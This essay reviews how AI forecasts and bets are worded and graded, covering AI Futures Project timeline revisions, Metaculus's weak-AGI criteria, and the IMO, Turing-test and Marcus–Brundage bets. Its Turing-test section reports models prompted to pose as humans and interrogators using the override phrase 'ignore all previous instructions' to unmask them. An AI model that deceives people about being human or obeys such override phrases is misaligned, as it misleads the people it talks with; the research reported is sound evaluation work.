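In early January 2026, several newspapers reported on the new model. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described him as a leading "doomsayer" who was rethinking the end of humanity.

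AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published on 27 January 2026, objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the group's old mode with a new model result or a new median. The mode is earlier than the median in the group's forecasts, so part of the reported delay was only a change of statistic. The newspapers had also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site defaulted to the settings of Lifland, who expected everything to take longer than Kokotajlo did.

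Comparing each person's median with his own earlier one gives a smaller shift. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers correctly reported that the authors now expected AGI later, but overstated the delay. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently.

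Their reply included a history of both men's medians for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
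| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The entries before 2024 are less solid than the later ones, which rest on firmer records. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure was reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040, and his November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return". The authors' full history also includes a November 2023 median of 2027, which was for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. They treat all three as forecasts of AGI.

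In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half closer again, because coding agents had improved faster than the authors expected. Elon Musk's forecasts of AGI, by contrast, have mostly moved later, about a year at a time. A forecaster who moves dates in both directions and explains each change is more likely to be responding to evidence than protecting a prediction.

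### "After all"

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said that the takeoff would probably happen in 2027 "after all". All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher that year unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The authors took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which they judged to be five months ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, as Jurkovic assumed in 2025, that would make overall progress only about 1.45 times as fast (0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5).

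So by November, reality was ahead of the scenario on the indicator where the scenario had done worst in February. AI may have advanced that much in nine months, but the two results also come from different evidence. The February grade relied on surveys and a trial with open-source programmers, whereas the November figure describes conditions inside one company. "Five months ahead" also covers only one indicator, so it doesn't replace the 70–90% that the authors had calculated from many.

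The authors said openly that the result surprised them badly. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. Nobody can yet grade the 2025 scenario's central prediction, and the authors' own models had moved away from it for most of the time since, so the words "after all" could wrongly suggest that the scenario had been right and the later doubts mistaken.

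In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that METR's evidence is only about automating AI research. Going from that to AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI research, which could take much longer to collect. He also thought more computing power for experiments had probably caused some of the acceleration. These objections are strong against the TED-AI forecast but weaker against the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

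Tadepalli summarized the authors as predicting superintelligence in 2027. The authors define superintelligence as more advanced than TED-AI, and they gave TED-AI itself only about an even chance. A critic grading them at the end of 2027 should use the milestone they named and the probability they gave it.

### Which changes were redefinitions

Most of the changes were either ordinary updates or redefinitions that the authors announced.

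| Change | Kind | What readers can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Later and earlier medians | Update | Each person's old medians |
| Revised model, May 2025 | Update, unannounced at first | April and May results side by side |
| Corrected time-horizon curve | Announced redefinition of the yardstick | Grades against both curves |
| Shorter list of predictions, August 2026 | Announced redefinition of scope | The full list from February |
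| Automated coder as first milestone | Announced redefinition of capability | The new model's date for the superhuman coder |
| Fastest feasible development | Announced clarification of conditions | Little, if a slowdown happens |

The May 2025 revision is the exception. Lifland moved his two models' medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030, and later apologized for posting the change without announcing it. Lifland and Jurkovic now show both sets of results with their dates. They also record that they changed one upper limit from 2050 to "after 2050" four days after publication.

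With records like these, outsiders can reject the authors' choices without redoing their work. Someone who distrusts the category average can use the 84%, and someone who thinks the published graph should count can use the 0.66. Readers could also correct the newspapers' mistake, because the April 2025 medians were on file.

Disclosure helps readers less when the figures rest on judgement. The authors choose the indicators, estimate some of the outcomes and then grade the result. For example, they had "extremely wide uncertainty" about the largest training runs because companies no longer reveal how much computing power they use. Readers can average those estimates differently but can't easily replace them. An outside grader would lack the same data but would have no stake in how well the scenario scores.

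## Metaculus's question on weakly general AI

On the forecasting website Metaculus, volunteers answer questions with written resolution criteria, and the site's administrators decide the outcomes. One popular question is when "the first weakly general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In the second half of 2026 it had about 1,800 forecasters and was still open, although AI systems had by then done many things that seem much harder than its tests.

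An AI system must pass four tests, and a fifth clause requires the same system to pass them all.

| Part | What the criteria require |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, such as WinoGrande |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of this American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages |
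| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play |
| Unified system | Be integrated enough to, for example, explain an exam answer or describe its progress in the game |

Early copies of the criteria used these tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". Later copies say "AI system", and the title now includes "weakly". The tests stayed almost the same, but the claim attached to passing them became more modest.

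### The Turing test after the Loebner Prize

In a typical Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind, launched in 1990. The most humanlike program won a prize each year, but none ever won the silver prize. The contest last used its traditional format in 2018. In 2019, members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs, and the contest then ended.

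The criteria could outlast the contest because they require only a test "of the type" that would win silver, but the contest used several types of test. In 2008 and 2009, judges had five minutes to question a person and a program side by side, and from 2010 they had 25 minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from around mid-2023, uses the 2018 rules, under which four judges each questioned every program and a winner had to fool half the judges.

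Under those rules, even a perfect imitation could lose. If all four judges are guessing, the chance that at least two pick the program as the human is 11/16, or 69%. A weak program could also win by luck, since one that fools each judge 23% of the time has about a 23% chance of fooling at least two of the four. The word "reliably" in the criteria matters because a single contest with four judges would be weak evidence of how good the program was.

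The best evidence that AI can pass comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers for conversations of up to five minutes, in which an interrogator questioned a person and an AI system at the same time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included to check that people were paying attention, 23% of the time.

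GPT-4.5 reached 73% only when its instructions told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona, interrogators judged it to be the human 36% of the time. Most interrogators made small talk, but the few who said something strange or tried a trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate. A Loebner judge with 25 minutes would have had more time for such tricks, so the 73% probably overstates how well GPT-4.5 would have done under the 2018 rules.

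AI arguably passed this part of the question in March 2025 if the 2008 format is the standard, but someone who prefers the 2018 format can say that Jones and Bergen ran a different test. The post on the silver medal supports the stricter view by stressing that expert judges had 100 minutes in total to look for a weak point. But some of the judges were not experts on AI, including a television presenter in 2014 and a film director in 2015.

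The question is still open, but that does not show which view Metaculus takes, since AI would have to pass the other tests too. There is little direct evidence of how newer models do on the Turing test. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, but for the Turing test it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

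Safety training and good general knowledge can also reveal that a judge is talking to a model. A judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and get the standard refusal, or ask for the population of Norway and get an exact answer that few people would know. A company could train a model to avoid both responses, but would do so only if it wanted the model to pass as human.

Metaculus also had a question about the silver standard alone, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution. The combined estimate of its 791 forecasters was 60%. It is unclear how Metaculus resolved it.

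### Pronouns and school mathematics

A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The piano would not go through the door because it was too narrow", followed by a question about what "it" refers to. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these questions in 2012 as an improvement on the Turing test, because answering them seems to require common sense.

*The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated news article, reported in March that Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four tests passed. By this account, GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 an equivalent of the Loebner test.

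The article doesn't specify which set of schemas GPT-3 passed, although the criteria require a robust one. It also confuses score with percentile by stating that GPT-4's "75% score" on the SAT put it in the 75th percentile, and it doesn't give a separate result for mathematics. The conclusion is still very probably right for current models. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. A system at that level should easily reach the required SAT mathematics score, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016.

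Older copies of the criteria for the SAT test allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, though they allow other mathematics problems. For years, this limit was harder to satisfy than the mathematics requirement. It was a reasonable guard against memorized answers, but companies that train on much of the internet have probably included far more than ten exams, and they rarely publish what they used. A strict reading could have kept the question open indefinitely, even if AI could do any mathematics.

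A 2026 copy of the criteria omits the limit. It is unclear when or how Metaculus removed it, or whether it told forecasters. The change fixes a defect, since nobody outside an AI company could have checked the old condition. It also makes an early resolution more likely, so a forecaster who chose a late date because of the old wording would now be worse off than one who had never read it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

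The remaining test is the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which gives points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets few clues about what to do. Language models instead have trouble carrying out the right moves. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified that it should fetch the key but consistently failed to make the moves needed to get it.

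Newer models still struggle with fast games. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 Atari games for 30 seconds at a time, pausing the game while the model chose its moves. On 16 of the games, the researchers could also run programs trained only for that game, and those programs came first on 14. The general models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and when given a long history, they sometimes repeated old sequences of moves regardless of what was on the screen.

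This is only indirect evidence about the Metaculus question. The 20 games don't include *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the researchers avoided games with sparse feedback. Thirty seconds of play also can't show what a model would learn in 100 hours. None of the models was as recent as Astra, which scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, or 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. According to AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It is evidently good at working out how a new game works, but *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires the separate skill of timing moves, such as jumps over a moving skull.

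Finding out would not cost much. At ten actions a second, the rate Fu and colleagues used, 100 hours of play comes to 3.6 million actions. Their models chose up to ten actions per request and read about 5,000 tokens (word fragments or pieces of an image) each time, so the run would take 1.8 to 18 billion tokens. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, that is $3,600 to $36,000. A serious attempt would need a longer memory and cost more, but an AI company could easily afford it. When Mollick wrote that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now", he apparently had such an attempt in mind.

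AI companies have little reason to attempt the 1984 game, because customers don't buy models to play it. The missing result may therefore reflect a lack of ability or interest, and the forecast date depends partly on whether anyone tries.

The clause on unified systems was meant to stop people from bundling a chatbot with a separate game-playing program and calling the result general. The three successes that Mollick credited came from three different models, so they don't satisfy the clause, though a later model could probably repeat all of them.

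The clause fits today's AI agents less well, because an agent can write and train a game-playing program by itself. The criteria don't settle whether the result is one system that made its own tool or the kind of bundle that the clause forbids. They also don't settle whether a model counts as the same system when it chats under instructions to act like a slangy young person and then takes the SAT without them.

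### The forecasts over time

Metaculus also has a stronger version of the question, which leaves out "weakly" and has harder tests. The table gives the community's forecasts for both. Two dates in brackets are quartiles, meaning the community gave a 25% chance that the event would come before the earlier date and a 25% chance that it would come after the later one.

| When | Weak question | Strong question |
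|---|---|---|
| Around mid-2023 | 25% chance by July 2024 | No figure |
| Around mid-2024 | Median 2027 | Median 2032 |
| March 2026 | No figure | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036) |

The March 2026 figure comes from a copy of the strong question kept by Longterm Wiki. At an earlier point, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the community's date for the weak question was 18 October 2025. (Manifold is a site where people bet play money on events.)

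The weak question's median date barely moved, since it was about three years away in 2024 and roughly one year away in 2026. The strong question's median moved almost two years closer between March and the later copy. AI capabilities were growing fast in those months, but that did not make anybody more likely to organize a long Turing test or run an old video game for 100 hours. Forecasters who took these practical obstacles seriously had good reason to leave the weak question's date unchanged.

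Some forecasts were probably out of date. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning the game in under 30 minutes. In August 2025, its lower quartile was 27 March 2025, already five months in the past. Either some of its 61 forecasters thought an AI had done it without anyone reporting it, or they had not updated their forecasts. Old forecasts like these make a community's date earlier than its active members would put it.

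A delay in resolving the weakly general AI question can also distort other questions. One asks how many months will pass between the first "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, and its median forecast was 28.1 months. If the count starts only when an AI system has explored the 24 rooms, a late start will make the interval look shorter than it was.

### Letter and intent

Some forecasters think that people on Metaculus should predict only when the written criteria will be met. The criteria are public, and anyone who forecasts from a general feeling about AGI is answering a different question. In 2024 one critic argued on these grounds that the community's dates were far too early. The critic doubted that companies would, within three years, stop their models from refusing requests, and that any leading model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams.

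The title supports this view because it requires a system to be "tested" and "publicly announced", so it isn't enough that some model could probably pass. However, the descriptions of the individual tests refer to what a system is "able to" do, and someone who cares about ability could cite that phrase instead.

Others give more weight to the question's purpose. Journalists and policy analysts quote its date as a forecast of AGI, and few of their readers ever see detailed criteria such as the 24 rooms. As a measure of AGI, the tests could be passed too early or too late. They are all fairly short, so a system might pass every one and still be unable to do an office job that requires weeks of work. But in a discussion below the post on the Loebner medal, one commenter argued that an AI that fully automated AI research would soon be able to win silver, which would put the "weak" milestone after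 a much more important one.

One forecaster sees the game as an important part of the criteria rather than an accident of wording, and has said that without it the question would be far from AGI. It is reasonable to expect a general system to learn an unfamiliar task from visual input with little guidance, even if this game is an odd choice.

Which forecasters score better depends on which of the two readings Metaculus uses. Suppose that in 2023 one forecaster gave a 20% chance that the question would resolve by the end of 2026, expecting that nobody would run the tests, and another gave 80%, expecting that chatbots would seem generally intelligent by then. If the deadline passes without a qualifying system, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.64 respectively. If Metaculus decided instead that some model had met the spirit of the question, the scores would be reversed, and the forecaster who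 had relied on the written rules would have the worse score.

The "silver" question raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A forecaster who stayed at the community's 60% would score 0.16 if the question resolved "yes" on a generous reading of the Turing test, and 0.36 if it resolved "no" under the Loebner rules. Annulment would remove the forecast from the record. If Metaculus switched readings after scoring a question, every forecaster's score on it would change, even though none of them had changed a prediction.

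The community's date is also hard to interpret before the question resolves if forecasters read the question differently. If half of them expect the idea to come true around 2025 and the other half expect the tests to be passed around 2030, the combined median can fall on a date in between that neither half expects.

Metaculus should follow the question's wording wherever it is clear, because forecasters can read the wording in advance but can't know how a resolver will interpret its intent. Intent should settle only what the wording leaves unclear, such as what counts as a Loebner-type test now that there is no Loebner Prize. Metaculus could announce how many minutes and judges it requires, and whether a persona is allowed, before anyone runs the test, since any such announcement made after a company has published a result will look like a decision about that company.

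### Rewriting the test

The strong question sets its own rules for a Turing test instead of referring to the Loebner Prize. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria, which start with a two-hour adversarial Turing test, where participants can send text, images and audio and the judges try to expose the machine. The strong question also requires a complex physical task, so a system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would fail. The expected year on Manifold was 2036, but that is a mean, which a few very late forecasts can pull well past the median.

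Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who has written several questions about AGI, later proposed relying on a Turing test alone and defined its terms in more detail:

- **Long.** The AI communicates with the judges for at least two hours without a break.
- **Informed.** The judges and the human participants are all experts on current AI and how it fails.
- **Adversarial.** The judges try to unmask the AI, and the human participants try to show that they are human.
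- **Passing.** At least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

With five human participants, the last rule means that at least half the judges must rank at least one person below the AI. If the AI imitates a human perfectly, each judge has a five-in-six chance of doing this, and the chance that at least two of four judges do is about 98%, compared with 69% under the Loebner rules. Barnett made a perfect imitation much less likely to fail by bad luck. The threshold is lenient because the AI has to beat only the least convincing human, but two hours with experts is a far harder test than five minutes with students.

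This wording avoids the weakness of the Loebner clause, which depended on one contest. (A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor also has its own written Turing test.) The Metaculus wording still requires judgement, because Metaculus administrators decide whether a test was well designed and free of cheating. Somebody also has to find enough experts and persuade them to spend hours on the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests would still be identifiable as an AI by its refusals, however capable it was.

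On Manifold, some people have tried to ask about weakly general AI directly. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 took its date from Metaculus but was to resolve "yes" only if "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. The market stood at 29%. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system clause, though the experts would not have had to apply either requirement. Another wouldn't bet at all because they thought industry experts were biased.

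Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* separates the strong question's written criteria from what they were meant to measure. It resolves only after the strong question does, based on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the strong question would turn out to be too weak. So little play money was at stake that this figure means little, and one person's comfort is a vague standard. But Metaculus can still score its forecasters on the written tests, while the Manifold market separately records whether passing them meant what people had expected.

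## Bets with written terms

Most Metaculus forecasters have no say in a question's wording. In a bet, both sides must accept the terms, so each has a reason to look for loopholes the other could use. This should produce better criteria than Amodei or OpenAI wrote alone. In three well-known bets about AI, the opponents did specify the test conditions more carefully, but they had more trouble choosing an event that would show who was right.

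### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, with large economic effects along the way, and Yudkowsky expects sharper jumps. In November 2021 they looked for an event in the next few years to which they gave different odds. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students try to solve six problems, worth 42 points in total, over two days with four and a half hours each day.

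In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a February 2022 post, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano treated this as exactly 16% when Yudkowsky did not raise it. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He set a rule for which problem counted as hardest, usually problem 6, so that nobody could choose it after seeing the results. They staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money.

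Both numbers were quick guesses. Christiano first said 4% for gold, then raised it to 8% after looking at old papers. Yudkowsky reached 16% by doubling a public forecast of 8%.

They borrowed most of their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for testing AI at the contest. It required developers to release the AI's code before the first day. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and Christiano didn't care about it either, so they dropped it. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano spelled out the remaining terms in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market:

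- The system has four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- It may generate many proofs but must choose one itself. A company can't make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- Only fully correct solutions count.
- The company chooses its software, settings and computers before the contest and changes nothing after seeing the problems.
- Christiano will accept the company's own grading if it looks defensible.

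The deadline remained ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the July contest. Christiano said he would have given the end-of-2025 version a 10% chance. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on an attempt late in the year, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Olympiad graders marked Google's solutions. OpenAI ran its own test, which it says followed the contestants' rules, and had three former medalists grade the proofs. Google DeepMind had reached silver standard a year earlier, but people had first translated the problems into formal language,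 and its systems took up to three days on some of them, according to the company as quoted by Willison.

The July results met the deadline under both readings, so the ambiguity did not matter. A reader commented below Christiano's post that the Manifold market resolved "yes", "with Paul confirming".

The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time that AI results at the Olympiad are hard to compare if companies can give their models more time, rewrite the questions or submit only the best of several attempts. Christiano's terms, set before the contest, covered all three. They did not mention hints, and Google had given its model general tips on Olympiad problems.

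Neither system solved problem 6, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen. It happened a year later. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the first perfect score by an AI, and ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) credited Huawei with one too.

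Other people who forecast "AI gold at the Olympiad" got different answers because their terms differed slightly. The betting market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* depended on two named AI prizes instead of the contest itself, and "no" traded at 99.9 cents on the dollar around the deadline. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) kept the condition that Yudkowsky had rejected, and its forecasters still expected a date in August 2026 after the bet was over.

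### How much the gold medal should change anyone's mind

Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought gold unlikely. His Brier score on the event is 0.71 (0.84²) and Christiano's is 0.85 (0.92²), both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

We can compare the two forecasters with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to the outcome divided by the probability the other gave. For a gold medal it is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor, or one bit. If no AI had won gold, it would have been 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.1 in Christiano's favor, or about an eighth of a bit.

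An observer who began with equal confidence in the two men's views should be 67% confident in Yudkowsky's after the gold medal, since 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) is about 0.67. Without a gold medal, that confidence would have fallen only from 50% to 48%. An observer who began 80% confident in Christiano's view should still favor it after the medal, at 67%.

Even these shifts are probably too large, because they assume that the two numbers follow from the two worldviews. If there is only a 50% chance that they do, and both views otherwise imply the same 12% chance of gold, the probabilities become 14% and 10%, the ratio falls to 1.4, and the observer moves from 50% to 58%. One reader of Christiano's post proposed a ratio of about 1.05, which would move the observer to 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since each man had thought about the question for a few hours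 at most.

More bets would help. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were correct, each independent bet at these odds would add about 0.05 bits of evidence in his favor on average (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13), so he would need between 65 and 70 of them to reach odds of ten to one.

Christiano had written in 2022 how he would change his mind if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in AI's power, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would raise them by less if an AI won gold in only some years and without solving the hardest problems, and this weaker result is the one that occurred. He also listed what the result would not test, including whether AI progress is smooth in fields where many people are competing. Mathematical proof was not such a field because it had attracted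 little investment.

Christiano's post contains no matching list from Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky stressed in the comments that he had first named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. None of these events would have settled the argument soon.

The 2025 problems were also a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for "brutal" ones. The five problems that the AI systems solved were rated 5 to 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. AI had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 contest, so the medal showed better reliability but little new ability. A slightly harder third problem could have reversed the outcome of the bet without revealing much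 more about AI.

Another reason for caution, according to Christiano, is that Yudkowsky picked this event because they disagreed about it so much. Someone who makes a hundred forecasts will have a few bad ones, and a good opponent will bet against those. A lost bet therefore makes the loser look like a worse forecaster than a random sample of their predictions would.

### A Turing test with a 2029 deadline

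In *Bet 1*, Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, so they had to write terms that would last 27 years. Kapor bet that no computer will. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he is right and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the agreed procedure. A committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the foils.

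*Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the bet's rules, which require the interviews to take place by instant messaging "as that concept is understood in the year 2001". Without that phrase, Kapor could argue in 2029 that people now talk by video, so the computer needs a convincing face, or Kurzweil could ask for a shorter test because people have become used to brief exchanges.

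No other test counts, because the two men bet on this procedure. A Loebner Prize medal would not have settled the bet, and neither does Jones and Bergen's result for GPT-4.5, since their conversations lasted at most five minutes. In 2014, some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it and did not claim victory. Accepting the claim would have favored his side of the bet, but he kept to the harder test he had agreed to.

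The rules let the committee use its "best judgment" to choose the people, which is a lot of discretion, since expert judges would make the test much harder. "By 2029" is also slightly ambiguous, since it could mean before 2029 begins. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) uses the end of that year as the deadline, and in September 2025 its forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass by then.

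### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made the broadest of the three bets. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, grouped by whether Marcus and Brundage would expect them of ordinary adults, experts or the most accomplished people. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

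| Task | Human standard | What the judges must interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Whether the AI knows "when to laugh" |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | How often "reliably" is |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | "Engaging" |
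| Learn the basics of a new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | "Almost any" game |
| Write legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | "Cogent, persuasive" |
| Write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain description | Expert | How often "reliably" is |
| Write books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most accomplished | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| Write screenplays | Most accomplished | "Oscar-caliber" |
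| Make scientific discoveries | Most accomplished | "Paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" |
| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most accomplished | How much extra reading a proof may require |

Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. At those odds, the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (20 / 22). Marcus could accept if he thought Brundage's chance was anywhere below that, and according to a note in the terms, readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. Nobody can therefore calculate a likelihood ratio for this bet, although they can for the Olympiad.

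Brundage wins if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require work worthy of a major prize, so even if AI does the other seven, he still needs one of those three. The outcome may well depend on whether a panel thinks a book or screenplay is good enough for a prize it hasn't won. An early reader of the terms said the three prize-level tasks go beyond what he expected of AGI, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

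The terms handle practical obstacles better than the Metaculus question on weakly general AI does. The judges, whom Marcus and Brundage must both approve, decide whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They are not supposed to count a task as failed merely because nobody has tried it. Ten completely separate systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed. The two men also left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

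They have since amended the text and marked the changes. Obituaries must now match the length and quality of those in the New York Times. For the proofs, the AI must succeed on all 20 of 20 papers, but a paper counts only if its background is already in computer-checkable libraries or can be traced back to them with at most N pages of extra reading. N is still "TBA". A system that converts 95% of papers correctly would pass this test only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

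The bet has just over a year to run. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that the video game task may be close, although general models tested earlier in 2026 played fast Atari games badly. OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October, so the requirement to write long programs "reliably" may still be an obstacle. In January 2025, almost two years ago, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%.

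### Clear terms and the wrong question

The three pairs fixed different parts of the test.

| Bet | Fixed in writing | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Contest, medal, time limit, attempts | Exact deadline; borderline grading, with no outside judge |
| Kapor and Kurzweil | Number of judges and foils, length, medium, pass mark | Who the judges and foils are |
| Marcus and Brundage | Tasks, number needed, date, approximate cost | Quality of most of the work; how general the systems must be |

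Having an opponent helped improve the terms. Yudkowsky objected to a condition that had nothing to do with what AI can do, and Brundage's bet leaves out robotics partly because he had paid less attention to it. But some of the best corrections came from outsiders. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised the problem with the proofs task, and former Olympiad contestants warned Christiano that some problems are hard for people but easy for machines. Christiano wrote the detailed Olympiad terms with little input from Yudkowsky. A lone forecaster could get much of the same benefit by publishing draft terms and inviting criticism.

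Two people can also agree on clear terms for a bet about an event that has little to do with their dispute. Christiano wrote that plenty of other questions were relevant to the deeper issues, but that he and Yudkowsky could not find one where their odds differed. They bet on the Olympiad because it was a disagreement they could settle. After the gold medals, one reader admitted having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

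Kurzweil could win his bet despite being wrong about the method. He expected programs that think like people to come from reverse-engineering the human brain, but today's chatbots learned mainly from huge amounts of text. Kapor argued that a computer couldn't pass the test because it lacks human experience. If one does pass, he will have been wrong about the test, but he could still say that the machine describes grief or hunger without having felt either.

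Marcus would win the bet if AI did seven of his ten tasks and failed only at books, screenplays and discoveries of prize standard, even though most people would see such a system as a defeat for his scepticism about AI. Both men agree that eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they don't say what seven would show.

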